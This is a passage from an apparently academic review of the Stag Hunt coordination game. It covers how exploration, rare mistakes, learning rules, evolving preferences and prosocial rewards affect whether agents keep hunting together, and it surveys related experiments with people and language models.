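A pair that hunts together can still go back to foraging. Either agent may explore too much, rare mistakes may coincide, a new partner may never learn to hunt, or the agents may lose their concern for each other. In the grid-world tests by Tang and colleagues and by Yasir and colleagues, agents kept hunting after the original reward returned, but the tests were too short to rule out these risks.

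### Exploration

As before, a selfish agent in the running example prefers to hunt when its partner forages in up to 25% of rounds. For a fully prosocial agent, the limit is 62.5%. How much exploration these limits allow depends on how the agents explore.

Suppose each agent picks an action at random in a fixed share of rounds. Half of these random actions are hunts, so selfish agents keep hunting as long as that share is no more than half. Fully prosocial agents keep hunting whatever the share, because even a wholly random partner hunts half the time. On a grid, agents tolerate much less randomness, because one wrong move can spoil a hunt. In the earlier example, a hunt needs eight correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from at each step. A selfish agent then stops hunting if its partner moves at random in more than about 5% of steps, and a fully prosocial agent stops at about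 15%.

Many Q-learners use Boltzmann exploration, which makes them explore more when two actions look about equally good. The odds of hunting rather than foraging are e^(d/T), where d is the estimated value of hunting minus that of foraging, and T is a temperature that sets how much the agent explores. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) proves that at any T above zero, two such learners settle at a rest point and never cycle. A coordination game can have three rest points at low temperatures, but only one above a critical temperature.

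For two selfish agents in the running example, a rest point is a hunting probability x that satisfies

ln[x/(1 − x)] = (4x − 3)/T.

The next table gives the temperature at which the rest point near joint hunting disappears, with T in the same units as the payoffs.

| | Hunting disappears above | Hunting rate just before |
|---|---|---|
| **Two selfish agents** | T = 0.28 | 92% each |
| **One selfish, one fully prosocial** | T = 0.64 | 68% and 87% |
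| **Two fully prosocial agents** | never | – |

Two selfish agents stop coordinating on the hunt while each still hunts 92% of the time, far above the 75% threshold. When one forages slightly more, hunting looks less valuable to the other, which then forages more too. Making one agent fully prosocial more than doubles the highest temperature at which the pair keeps hunting.

For two fully prosocial agents, joint foraging disappears once the temperature (T) rises above about 0.52. This suggests that a designer who wants prosociality to be temporary could train both agents with prosocial rewards at a temperature above 0.52, lower it below 0.28, and only then restore the selfish rewards. At T = 0.25, the selfish pair keeps hunting about 97% of the time. If the designer restores the selfish rewards while T is still 0.5, the pair ends up foraging, and lowering the temperature afterwards does not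 bring the hunt back.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* proves that, for any number M, however large, a period of exploration can multiply every agent's long-run payoff by at least M in some games and divide it by at least M in others. The paper also shows that these learners behave as if they were maximising their reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by the exploration rate. The bonus that Peysakhovich and Lerer gave their agents in Markov Stag Hunt therefore acts much like a temperature, and a designer would need to reduce it before restoring selfish rewards.

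Games with many actions also have a critical exploration rate. In the simulations of *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), Q-learning converges to a single rest point above this rate, which rises with the number of players.

Too much exploration can also stop a prosocial agent from leading a selfish partner. In the game with h = 5, c = 4, m = 2 and g = 0, an agent with α = 0.6 prefers hunting whatever its partner does, so joint hunting is the only equilibrium. But if this agent explores at T = 2 and its selfish partner at T = 0.1, the pair can settle at a point where the agent hunts 57% of the time and the partner forages 95% of the time, because the partner does better by hunting only if the agent hunts in more than two-thirds of rounds. Kianercy and Galstyan found that games with a single equilibrium can have extra rest points like this when the two agents explore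 at different rates. These points vanish once both agents explore little enough, so an agent meant to lead its partner should explore little.

### Rare mistakes over a very long run

Agents that rarely explore still make occasional mistakes, and over a long enough run many agents will make one at the same time. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, show that as such mistakes become rarer, a population playing a symmetric game with two actions spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which economists therefore call stochastically stable.

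The result comes from counting mistakes, as in Mohammadi and colleagues' work on risk attitudes. Suppose 20 agents meet at random and play the running example. Each agent plays the best reply to the number who hunted in the last round, but in 5% of rounds it does the opposite by mistake. Selfish agents hunt if at least 15 agents hunted in the last round. Six mistakes in one round are therefore enough to switch the whole population from hunting to foraging, because they leave only 14 hunters, while switching it from foraging to hunting takes 15 mistakes in one round.

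| | Mistakes needed to leave hunting | Average wait (rounds) | Mistakes needed to leave foraging | Average wait (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish population** | 6 | 3,000 | 15 | 2.7 quadrillion |
| **Fully prosocial population** | 13 | 1.5 trillion | 8 | 350,000 |

Over the long run, the selfish population hunts in about one round in a trillion, and the fully prosocial population forages in about one round in four million. If a designer removes prosociality after the population has learned to hunt, the population is therefore predicted to forage in almost every round over the long run. Hunting lasts in this sense only if it stays risk-dominant, which in the running example requires α values that sum to more than 2/3.

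Suppose the two agents in a single pair are each certain that the other will hunt, and their beliefs move by 0.1 a round. If both are selfish, five mistaken choices to forage in a row by one agent lead both to forage permanently. If both are fully prosocial, it takes eleven. At an error rate of 5%, the chance that a particular agent makes a mistake in every round of a given five-round run is about three in ten million. For an eleven-round run, the chance is about five in a quadrillion.

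Ellison (1993) points out in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that when all members of a large population meet one another, history largely determines play over any realistic period. With 100 selfish agents instead of 20, the population leaves joint hunting only after 26 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait for this rises from 3,000 rounds to about 360 billion. Once a designer has moved a large population to joint hunting, it may therefore stay there for all practical purposes, even though the long-run prediction is foraging.

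Ellison finds that the long-run forces can take effect much sooner when agents interact only with a few neighbours. Suppose the 100 agents stand in a ring and each plays only with the agents on either side. A selfish agent with one hunting and one foraging neighbour has a 50% chance of meeting a hunter, so it forages. If two adjacent agents forage by mistake in the same round, they keep each other foraging, and foraging spreads by one agent on each side per round. At an error rate of 5%, some adjacent pair makes this mistake about every five rounds. All 100 agents can be foraging within about 50 rounds after that.

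The same ring helps fully prosocial agents. They do better by hunting when more than 3/8 of their neighbours hunt, so one hunting neighbour out of two is enough, and hunting can spread from two adjacent hunters to a whole ring of foragers. Local interaction speeds up convergence to whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant.

The counts also assume that agents err equally often at both equilibria. Suppose selfish agents in the population of 20 make a mistake once in 1,000 rounds when they are hunting, but experiment in 10% of rounds when they are foraging and earning less. The population then hunts more than 99% of the time, even though it still takes 15 mistakes to leave foraging and only six to leave hunting. A designer could therefore protect joint hunting among selfish agents by making them explore less when they are doing well.

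### Learners with stored estimates

The agents in Mailath and colleagues' work respond to how well each action currently does. A Q-learner, however, corrects its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action, so a short run of bad luck can have a lasting effect.

Suppose two selfish Q-learners in the running example rate hunting at 2 and foraging at 1, with a step size of 0.1. If one experiments with foraging three times in a row, the other's estimate of hunting falls to 0.92, and it starts foraging. While it forages, that estimate stays the same, even if its partner returns to the hunt. After three lone hunts, the partner starts foraging too. The belief learners described above would have recovered from three mistakes, because a belief learner raises its estimate that its partner will hunt whenever it sees the partner hunt, even while it is foraging itself.

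Returning to joint hunting gets harder with time, because each time an agent tries hunting alone, its estimate of hunting's payoff falls further toward −2. From there, it takes 14 joint experiments in a row to bring both agents' estimates back above 1.

Stored estimates can also keep agents away from every equilibrium of the game. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2021) considers two Q-learners who each rate cooperation at the payoff for mutual cooperation and defection at the lower payoff for mutual defection. They keep cooperating even though either could gain by defecting, because neither tries it. When the learners rarely experiment, the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether the long-run outcome is mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The proof covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it shows that results for best-reply learners do not automatically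 apply to Q-learners.

In a Stag Hunt, the same effect can protect fully prosocial Q-learners. Such an agent gets a training reward of −0.5 when it forages while its partner hunts. If its estimate of foraging has fallen to that level, its partner's mistakes can't make hunting look worse than foraging, because hunting alone also gives −0.5. The protection weakens if both agents forage at the same time, because foraging then gives 1. It disappears if the agent returns to selfish rewards, because foraging then gives it 1 whatever its partner does, and it will learn this with enough exploration.

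### Learners with aspirations

Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, proves that if foraging is risk-dominant, two learners that reinforce rewarded actions and occasionally act at random spend almost all their time at joint foraging in the long run. The proof requires all payoffs to be positive, so applying it to the running example means adding 3 to each payoff.

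For joint hunting, the theorem requires that hunting be risk-dominant and that a lone hunter earn at least as much as the forager beside it. The second condition never holds under the game's own payoffs in a generalized Stag Hunt. Two fully prosocial agents meet it because a mismatch gives both the same training reward. The theorem then implies that they settle on joint hunting, provided that joint foraging is still an equilibrium under their training rewards, as it is in the running example. It doesn't guarantee this for selfish agents, even in games where hunting is risk-dominant.

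Chasparis then adds an aspiration level, a slowly changing average of the rewards an agent has received. If a reward meets or exceeds this level, the agent reinforces its action as before. If the reward falls short, the agent reinforces the action much less, and the larger the shortfall, the weaker the reinforcement.

With this change, joint hunting is the only stochastically stable outcome in every generalized Stag Hunt with positive payoffs, whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant. To leave either equilibrium, an agent must repeat an action that disappoints it. In the limit that the proof considers, agents reinforce all such actions equally weakly, so both equilibria are about equally hard to leave. They differ in how easily agents reach them from a mismatch, where one agent hunts and the other forages. Either agent can then improve its payoff by matching the other's action, but joining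 the hunt leads to the higher reward, so agents reinforce that step more strongly.

Chasparis tested both kinds of learner with h = 5, c = 3, m = 4 and g = 1. The game is not quite a generalized Stag Hunt, because c is below m, but foraging is risk-dominant, with a threshold of 0.6. Over ten runs at each length, the ordinary learners rarely hunted together. The learners with aspirations hunted together more often in longer runs, and nearly all the time in the longest. Adding noise to the rewards made little difference.

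This is the clearest evidence that selfish learners can sustain joint hunting in the long run without changes to their rewards. It comes from a one-shot game with two actions, though, and both agents have to use the rule. Chasparis also warns that smaller learning steps make behaviour steadier but can delay convergence longer than an engineer could accept.

### Partners that never adapt

All these results assume that the partner learns. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that an agent should play selfishly if its partner is not adaptive enough. In the running example, an agent loses 3 points each round it hunts beside a partner that always forages. If the agent starts out certain that its partner will hunt and its belief falls by 0.1 a round, a selfish agent stops hunting after three rounds, having lost 9 points, while a fully prosocial agent stops after seven, having lost 21.

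An agent with α above α* never gives up, so its loss grows without limit. In the game with h = 5, c = 4, m = 2 and g = 0, it loses 2 points a round and its partner gains 2, so the pair's total does not change. A designer who cares about the agent's own payoff, and not only the total, needs a rule for when the agent should stop.

A sensible rule is for the agent to keep hunting alone only while its partner could still be learning. Suppose a selfish partner in the running example starts out certain that the agent will forage, and its belief also moves by 0.1 a round. After the agent has hunted alone eight times, the partner puts the probability that the agent will hunt at 0.8, and it joins in the ninth round. A partner that doesn't join by then is not this kind of learner, and the agent should stop.

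Over 100 rounds, an agent that follows this rule ends up 68 points ahead of a forager if the partner learns and 27 points behind if it does not, so the attempt is worth making if the partner has more than a 28% chance of learning. With 32 rounds or fewer, it is never worth making, because too few joint hunts remain to make up for the points lost by hunting alone.

Prosociality alone does not produce this rule. A fully prosocial agent with a starting belief of 0.6 hunts alone three times and then stops. That is too early to win over the slow learner, and with the committed forager it wastes 9 points. A designer can do better by separating the decision to start hunting from the decision to stop, as Tang and colleagues did when they trained an agent to judge from a partner's behaviour whether to cooperate. The agent would use a high α to start hunting, then stop if the evidence showed that its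 partner was not changing.

### Preferences that evolve

So far, a designer has set each agent's α. In a population where successful agents leave more copies, α can change. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study this, called the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent acts on its preferences, including any concern for others, but the number of copies it leaves depends on its material payoff, meaning its payoff in the original game. A preference spreads if it leads its holder to get a higher material payoff than others do.

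Whether it does so depends on whether partners can see a newcomer's preferences. Suppose everyone is selfish and forages in the game with h = 5, c = 4, m = 2 and g = 0. A newcomer with α = 0.6 hunts in every meeting. If its partners can't tell it apart from the others, they keep foraging, and it earns 0 while they earn 2, so it soon disappears. If partners can see its preferences, they know it will hunt, so their best reply is to hunt too. The newcomer then earns 5 in every meeting, while two selfish agents who meet still earn 2 each.

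In the observable case, prosocial agents take over, but more and more slowly. Selfish agents do worse only when they meet each other, so if their share is s, they earn 3s less than prosocial agents on average. Under replicator dynamics, s eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t over time t, so a few selfish agents remain for a very long time.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) show in *Evolution of Preferences* that when agents can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out joint foraging in a Stag Hunt. They also show that when agents can't observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium is stable, including joint foraging. But even a slight chance of observing preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium. Newcomers can hunt together when they recognise each other and forage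 otherwise, so they earn more than the others at no risk.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) argue more broadly in *What to Maximize If You Must* that selection need not produce selfish agents. In almost every game they consider, some distortion of an agent's preferences raises its material payoff by changing how others respond to it. In a Stag Hunt, this advantage disappears once both agents are hunting stag, because the partner is already doing what the agent would want and no change in the agent's preferences can improve the partner's response.

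Altruism spread in the simulations of evolving preferences in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. This fits the case where agents can observe each other's preferences, because the simulated agents responded to how altruistic their partners were.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Jane Wang, Edward Hughes and colleagues trained reinforcement learners whose internal rewards evolved over generations, using two grid-world social dilemmas that were not Stag Hunts. Cooperation did not emerge when each agent had its own evolved reward and the researchers formed groups at random. It did emerge when they grouped cooperative agents together, or when all members of a group shared one evolved reward and selection acted on the group's results. In these games, an individual does better by leaving the work to others, so concern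 for the group needs protection that it may not need in a Stag Hunt.

### Whether selection keeps prosociality once everyone hunts

If everyone hunts, selfish and prosocial agents both earn h, and selection no longer favours either. On this argument, α could drift down by chance until hunting is no longer risk-dominant, which would leave the population open to collapse. Whether this happens depends on how confident agents are when they meet a new partner.

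Suppose that agents in the running example can't observe each other's preferences, and that every match lasts N rounds. If both agents start each match with a belief of 0.9 that the other will hunt, both hunt from the first round, and neither selfish nor prosocial agents have an advantage. But if some partners are committed foragers, who never hunt, a selfish agent wastes two lone hunts on each of them, while a fully prosocial agent wastes six and loses 12 more points than the selfish agent. Selection therefore works against prosociality in a confident population if it includes any committed foragers.

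Now suppose both agents start each match with a belief of only 0.6, perhaps because recent hunts failed. Selfish agents then begin by foraging, and fully prosocial agents begin by hunting. The table gives an agent's total payoff over the match.

| | Selfish partner | Fully prosocial partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent** | N | 2N − 2 |
| **Fully prosocial agent** | 2N − 8 | 2N |

If matches last more than eight rounds, the prosocial agent earns more with either kind of partner. With a selfish partner, it hunts alone twice at a loss but restores the joint hunt. With a prosocial partner, it hunts from the start, while a selfish agent would forage for two rounds first. Selection then maintains prosociality even if agents cannot observe each other's preferences. In a population that is already mostly prosocial, this holds as long as fewer than about 18% of partners are committed foragers.

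Selection therefore stops maintaining prosociality only while nothing disturbs the hunt. α can drift down during long undisturbed periods, and committed foragers push it down faster. Frequent moderate disturbances favour the agents that restart the hunt.

Disturbances can also come too late. Suppose drift has made half of the 20 agents in the earlier population selfish, and six mistakes then happen at once. The ten selfish agents stop hunting, but the ten prosocial agents continue because half the population still hunts, which is above their threshold of 3/8. Each prosocial agent now earns 0 on average and each selfish agent earns 1, so selection removes the prosocial agents.

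## Experiments with people and with language models

The learners described so far began with random policies or with beliefs a modeller chose. People and language models start a Stag Hunt with expectations about their partners, and people may also care about their partners. Experiments with both can test whether concern for a partner matters when players understand the game from the start.

### Low effort in large groups

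The best-known experiments with people use the weak-link game, in which groups of simulated learners failed. In one design from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each round, a student earned 60 cents plus 20 cents per unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents per unit of their own effort. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. The students could not talk, and after most rounds they learned only the lowest effort.

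*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that students' efforts varied widely in the first round and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort. In fixed pairs with the same payoffs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, effort drifted with no clear trend.

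The threshold belief accounts for much of this. One more unit of effort is worthwhile if the probability that everyone else matches it is at least one half. In a pair, this means that neither high nor low effort is risk-dominant, which fits the drift among changing partners. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 players has to match the effort with a probability of about 95%. Concern for the others doesn't lower that figure by much, since even a player who counted all 15 payoffs equally would need about 78%. Fixed pairs did better than this calculation implies, perhaps because a player could choose high effort to get the partner to raise theirs. Crawford thinks that players tried to influence later rounds only in fixed pairs.

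Some of the large groups later played a version in which effort was free. The highest effort is then never worse than any other, which is also true for a selfless player in the original game. In the first round 84% of players chose it, and by the fifth 96% did. When effort had a cost again, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

This resembles the grid-world experiments that changed a reward and later restored it, except that here the gain disappeared. Group size is one likely reason. If each of 15 players chooses 7 with a probability of 96%, all of them do so only 54% of the time, and one player choosing differently wastes everyone else's effort. The students had also seen effort collapse under the same payoffs before the free version began, so they had good reason to expect it to happen again. The result suggests that gains from temporary rewards can disappear in large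 groups that need unanimity, but it is weaker evidence about pairs.

Early choices had a much longer-lasting effect in a related game, where payoffs depended on the median effort of nine players. Nearly every group settled at its first-round median. A single cautious player can lower the minimum but has little effect on the median.

### Concern for a partner created in the laboratory

Chen and Chen (2011), in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, tested directly whether concern for others changes which equilibrium people reach. Two players each chose an effort between 110 and 170, and each received the lower of the two efforts minus 0.75 times their own effort. For any two effort levels, the threshold for choosing the higher one is 0.75(1 − α), as in the running example.

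Their prediction comes from the game's potential. If both players raise their effort by one unit, the potential changes by

1 − 1.5(1 − α),

which is positive when α is above 1/3. High effort becomes risk-dominant at the same point. Strangers with little concern for each other should therefore drift toward 110, and players with enough concern should drift toward 170.

An experimenter can't set a person's α, so Chen and Chen tried to raise it through group membership. They ran 18 sessions with 12 people each, nearly all students at the University of Michigan. In some sessions, people drew a red or green card and learned nothing else about their group. In others, the members of each group also chatted online about whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted two pictures. Everyone then played 50 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Depending on the session, partners came only from a player's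 own group or only from the other one. Control sessions had no groups.

The cards alone had no significant effect. After the chat, people who played within their own group chose efforts about 24 points higher than the controls did, and all three of these sessions moved toward 170. People who played against the other group did about the same as the controls. First-round choices in the chat sessions did not differ significantly from those of their controls, so the difference emerged as people learned, as we would expect if the threshold were lower.

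Chen and Chen then fitted a learning model in which players form beliefs from past rounds and usually choose the better reply. The table gives the value of α that best fits each session with the painting task.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control, no groups** | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| **Partners from own group** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **Partners from other group** | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

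The own-group estimates are all far above 1/3, as the theory requires, but they come from the same choices that α is supposed to explain. One session of ungrouped strangers has an estimate of 0.87, probably because they happened to coordinate well and not because they cared unusually much about each other. A convincing test would measure concern for others separately. People in own-group sessions also met fewer partners, the same five throughout, while controls met eleven. This can't fully explain why the own-group sessions did better, since people in other-group sessions met only six and did no better than the controls.

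Later evidence for the result is mixed. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) repeated 18 published experiments and found the original effect in 11. Chen and Chen's was one of the seven that did not replicate. In the replication, in Singapore, people read the rules of the effort game silently on their own screens. In the original experiment, in Michigan, an experimenter also read the rules aloud, so everyone knew that everyone else had heard them.

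Later sessions in Singapore compared the two procedures. Across all sessions with the rules read aloud, including the original ones, people chose about 18 points more with partners from their own group than with those from the other. Without the reading, the difference was about 7 points and not significant. But at one of the two Singapore universities, the effect was weak under both procedures. The sessions suggest that goodwill toward a partner helps most when a player is sure that the partner understands the game.

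Group identity can also lower effort. In *Which Hat to Wear?*, participants reminded of their ethnic identities were less likely than controls to choose high effort.

### Friends and shared earnings

Friendship might affect how people play through concern for their friends or through trust in them. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, recruited students in sets of four friends, then kept some sets together and split up others. Each group of four played a weak-link game for eight rounds, in which players chose an effort from 1 to 5. Each unit of the lowest effort in the group added 60 points to every player's payoff, and each unit of a player's own effort subtracted 50. The students also rated how close they felt to each member of their group.

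Sixteen of the 18 groups without friends ended at the lowest effort. Groups whose members felt closer reached higher efforts and sustained them. An outside laboratory found the same relationship with 276 new participants.

In that second study, the players also guessed the group's lowest effort each round and, at the end, divided money between themselves and another member. Gächter and colleagues estimate that 56% of the effect of closeness on effort worked through beliefs about the others. Another 27% worked through social preferences, but only because people in more generous groups expected more effort from each other. Generosity had no significant effect of its own after controlling for beliefs.

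That last finding does not fit well with the theory, in which a higher α makes a player willing to take the risk at a given belief. But the comparison favours beliefs. Players stated them every round, after seeing how earlier rounds had gone, so the beliefs partly reflect the group's success. The researchers measured generosity only once, in a different task. Gächter and colleagues call the breakdown tentative and acknowledge that it may understate the role of social preferences.

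Another experiment avoids the problem by changing the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues told groups of strangers that, with a known probability, the experimenters would pool the group's earnings and divide them equally. When pooling is certain, the players have a shared reward.

We can calculate, for each condition, the threshold for one more unit of effort and the effort level with the highest expected payoff against three players who choose at random.

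| Chance of pooling | Required chance that all three others match | Best effort against random players | Average lowest effort observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 83% | 1 | close to 1 |
| **50%** | 52% | 1 | slightly above 1 |
| **80%** | 33% | 2 | just below 2.5 |
| **100%** | 21% | 3 | 2.73 |

Three players choosing at random all choose an effort of at least 2 about 51% of the time, at least 3 about 22% and at least 4 about 6%. In the calculation, effort therefore rises no higher than 3 even with complete sharing, and people stopped at about the same level. Some of this agreement must be luck, because people don't begin by choosing at random. Still, it is the clearest sign that the pattern in simulated weak-link groups carries over to people: a shared reward raises the group's effort, but not to the maximum.

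Complete sharing of the money raised effort about as much as a closeness of nearly 5 on the seven-point scale would. Gächter and colleagues predict even higher effort for the closest groups, which suggests that something besides a common interest in the money raises effort among friends. The obvious candidate is that friends expect each other to try.

### What people infer from movement

In a spatial hunt, a person can watch what a partner is doing before committing to the stag. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, had people hunt in a grid maze with a computer partner. Two rabbits stayed still and were worth 10 points each. The stag was worth 20 points to each hunter, but it ran away and could be caught only if the hunters closed in from both sides. If a failed hunt earns nothing, the threshold for hunting the stag is a one-half chance that the partner will hunt it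 too.

*New approaches to investigating social gestures in autism spectrum disorder* describes a Stag Hunt in which the stag moved first, then the person, then the computer partner. The person could respond to the partner's last move, but lost points for every move that caught nothing, including those spent waiting to see what the partner would do. Yoshida and colleagues used people's moves to estimate whether they were reasoning about the partner's intentions and, if so, how many layers deep ("what does my partner think I will do?").

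The ability to read and send such signals seems to affect joint success. In *Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents*, people with more autistic traits cooperated less than people with fewer such traits when their computer partner modelled their intentions, but more when it picked its prey at random at the start of each game. These are correlations, but a simple difference in willingness to hunt stag would not explain why the pattern reversed with the type of partner.

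People also treat a learning partner differently from a fixed one. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* compared a computer agent that learned from rewards and costs with four that followed set strategies. People took longer over each move with the learner, and they walked further in games where they caught nothing. The paper suggests that they may have been trying to guide the learner toward the stag. If so, they were acting like a prosocial agent that hunts alone for a while to teach a selfish partner. But they could equally have walked further because a changing partner was hard to predict.

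Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, studied observers instead of players. They showed 37 people nine short scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to the hunter who caught it. To catch a stag, at least two hunters had to enter its square at the same moment, and they shared its 20 points. The observers saw a few moves at a time, judged who was cooperating with whom, and predicted what the hunters would do next.

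Shum and colleagues compared these judgments with a computer model. The model predicts how each hunter would move if it belonged to a given team, treating the team as a single planner that maximises its members' total reward. It then finds the arrangement of teams that makes the observed moves most likely. Its conclusions closely matched people's, and both needed only a few moves to reach them.

A made-up example shows why a few moves are enough to infer a hunter's goal. Suppose an observer thinks a hunter is equally likely to be after the stag or a hare. A hunter after the stag steps toward it 90% of the time, and one after a hare steps toward the stag 30% of the time. One step toward the stag raises the observer's belief that the hunter is after it to 75%, two raise it to 90% and three to 96%. In the running example, a selfish partner would be ready to join after the first step.

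The inference works because people already assume that movement is purposeful. Like forward induction, it fails among untrained agents because their steps toward the stag are usually accidental.

Observers can't learn much about a hunter's concern for others from its movements. In Shum and colleagues' game, two hunters who catch a stag together get 10 points each, while a hare is worth 1 point, so even a selfish hunter should go for the stag if it is more than 10% sure of a partner.

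### Language models in matrix games and repeated hunts

Language models differ from both people and untrained agents. Their training data contains a great deal of text about cooperation, probably including the Stag Hunt itself, and the prompt states the rules, so they don't have to discover by chance that two hunters can catch a stag.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two Stag Hunts in a set of two-player payoff tables. The standard one has h = 4, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0, and the riskier one adds 1 to every payoff except the lone hunter's. Other studies put models in groups where the hunt fails if even one agent chooses hare. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents each earn 10 if they all hunt stag, and an agent that chooses hare always earns 3. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information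 Networks* (2026), ten agents each earn 20 from a successful hunt, and an agent that chooses hare earns 12. In both games, an agent that hunts stag earns nothing if the hunt fails.

Hunting requires very different levels of trust under these payoffs. The next table gives the minimum probability with which each other player must hunt for an agent to do at least as well by hunting as by not hunting, assuming the others choose independently. A fully prosocial agent here counts every player's payoff equally.

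| Game | Selfish agent | Fully prosocial agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Two players, standard** | 67% | 17% |
| **Two players, riskier** | 75% | 25% |
| **Four players** | 67% | 42% |
| **Ten players** | 94% | 73% |

A model's rate of stag hunting in one of these games is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in another. Concern for the others could make a large difference in the pairs but would help less in the group of ten, because even a fully prosocial agent would need to trust nine others at once.

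The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the payoffs. In the ten-agent game, the prompt calls the game a stag hunt and adds that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag, which points the model toward the payoff-dominant equilibrium. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) studies a four-player hunt with and without messages. Its prompt draws attention to the danger instead, telling the model to weigh the risk of coordination failure and to predict what the other three will do. How often a language model hunts stag in these games may therefore reflect the advice in the prompt as well as the model's own expectations, whereas a trained agent receives no such advice.

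Repeated play doesn't make the models learners in the earlier sense either. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, the four agents play five rounds per game, and before each round every agent sends the others a non-binding one-word message. The agents can see all earlier messages, actions and payoffs from the current game, but each new game starts with an empty history. Any change between rounds comes from reading that history, because the model's parameters don't change. One failed hunt might make a model stop hunting stag entirely or have no effect on it, whereas a policy-gradient learner changes its policy in small steps. The basins of attraction that theorists calculate for gradient learning therefore need not apply to language models.

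In its experiments with unreliable information, *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) distinguishes between the action an agent chose, the action that later agents see, and whether the group met the threshold for a successful hunt. If someone replaces a few "stag" choices with "hare", the hunt can fail even though no agent has changed its mind. Only a later drop in how often the agents themselves choose stag would show that they had lost trust. Trained agents present the same measurement problem when they explore, because a hunt may fail due to a random move rather than a new policy.

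### Concern in a prompt and concern from training

A designer can tell a language model to care about its partner or train it on a reward that includes the partner's. An instruction doesn't fix a value of α, and the model may take "be cooperative" as an instruction to choose whichever action sounds cooperative. Training on a shared reward sets the reward weights exactly but doesn't determine what the model will learn from them.

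There is little evidence on either intervention in a Stag Hunt. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked models to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, but for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperators can be exploited. In training, stag hunting declined under collective rewards in *Avalon-M1*, which resembles the human groups in which a common interest did not produce enough trust.

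*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) comes closest to the grid-world experiments. It places language models in a spatial Stag Hunt as stand-ins for people and varies their attitude to risk with a line such as "You are risk averse." It measures the effect as the number of hare choices minus the number of stag choices, divided by the 15 total decisions, and treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as balanced. With so few decisions, a model that chose at random would fall outside that range about 30% of the time, so a single score is weak evidence of a lasting attitude. The prompt also changes the model's caution rather than its concern for its partner.

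No study found so far varies how prosocial a language model is in a Stag Hunt played over many steps on a grid, so it is an open question whether prosocial instructions or training would change the outcome.

A one-shot version would be easy to run if the experimenter controlled the model's expectations by stating the probability that the partner will hunt. The experimenter could vary this probability to find the point at which the model switches from foraging to hunting. In the running example, a switch at 60% would correspond to α = 0.2 and a switch at 37.5% to α = 0.5. A taste for risk could also lower the switching point, so the experimenter would next change only the partner's payoffs. A selfish model would not respond to that change, whatever its attitude to risk. The same test would work with people, and it would measure concern for the partner without relying on the repeated-game choices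 that this concern is supposed to explain.
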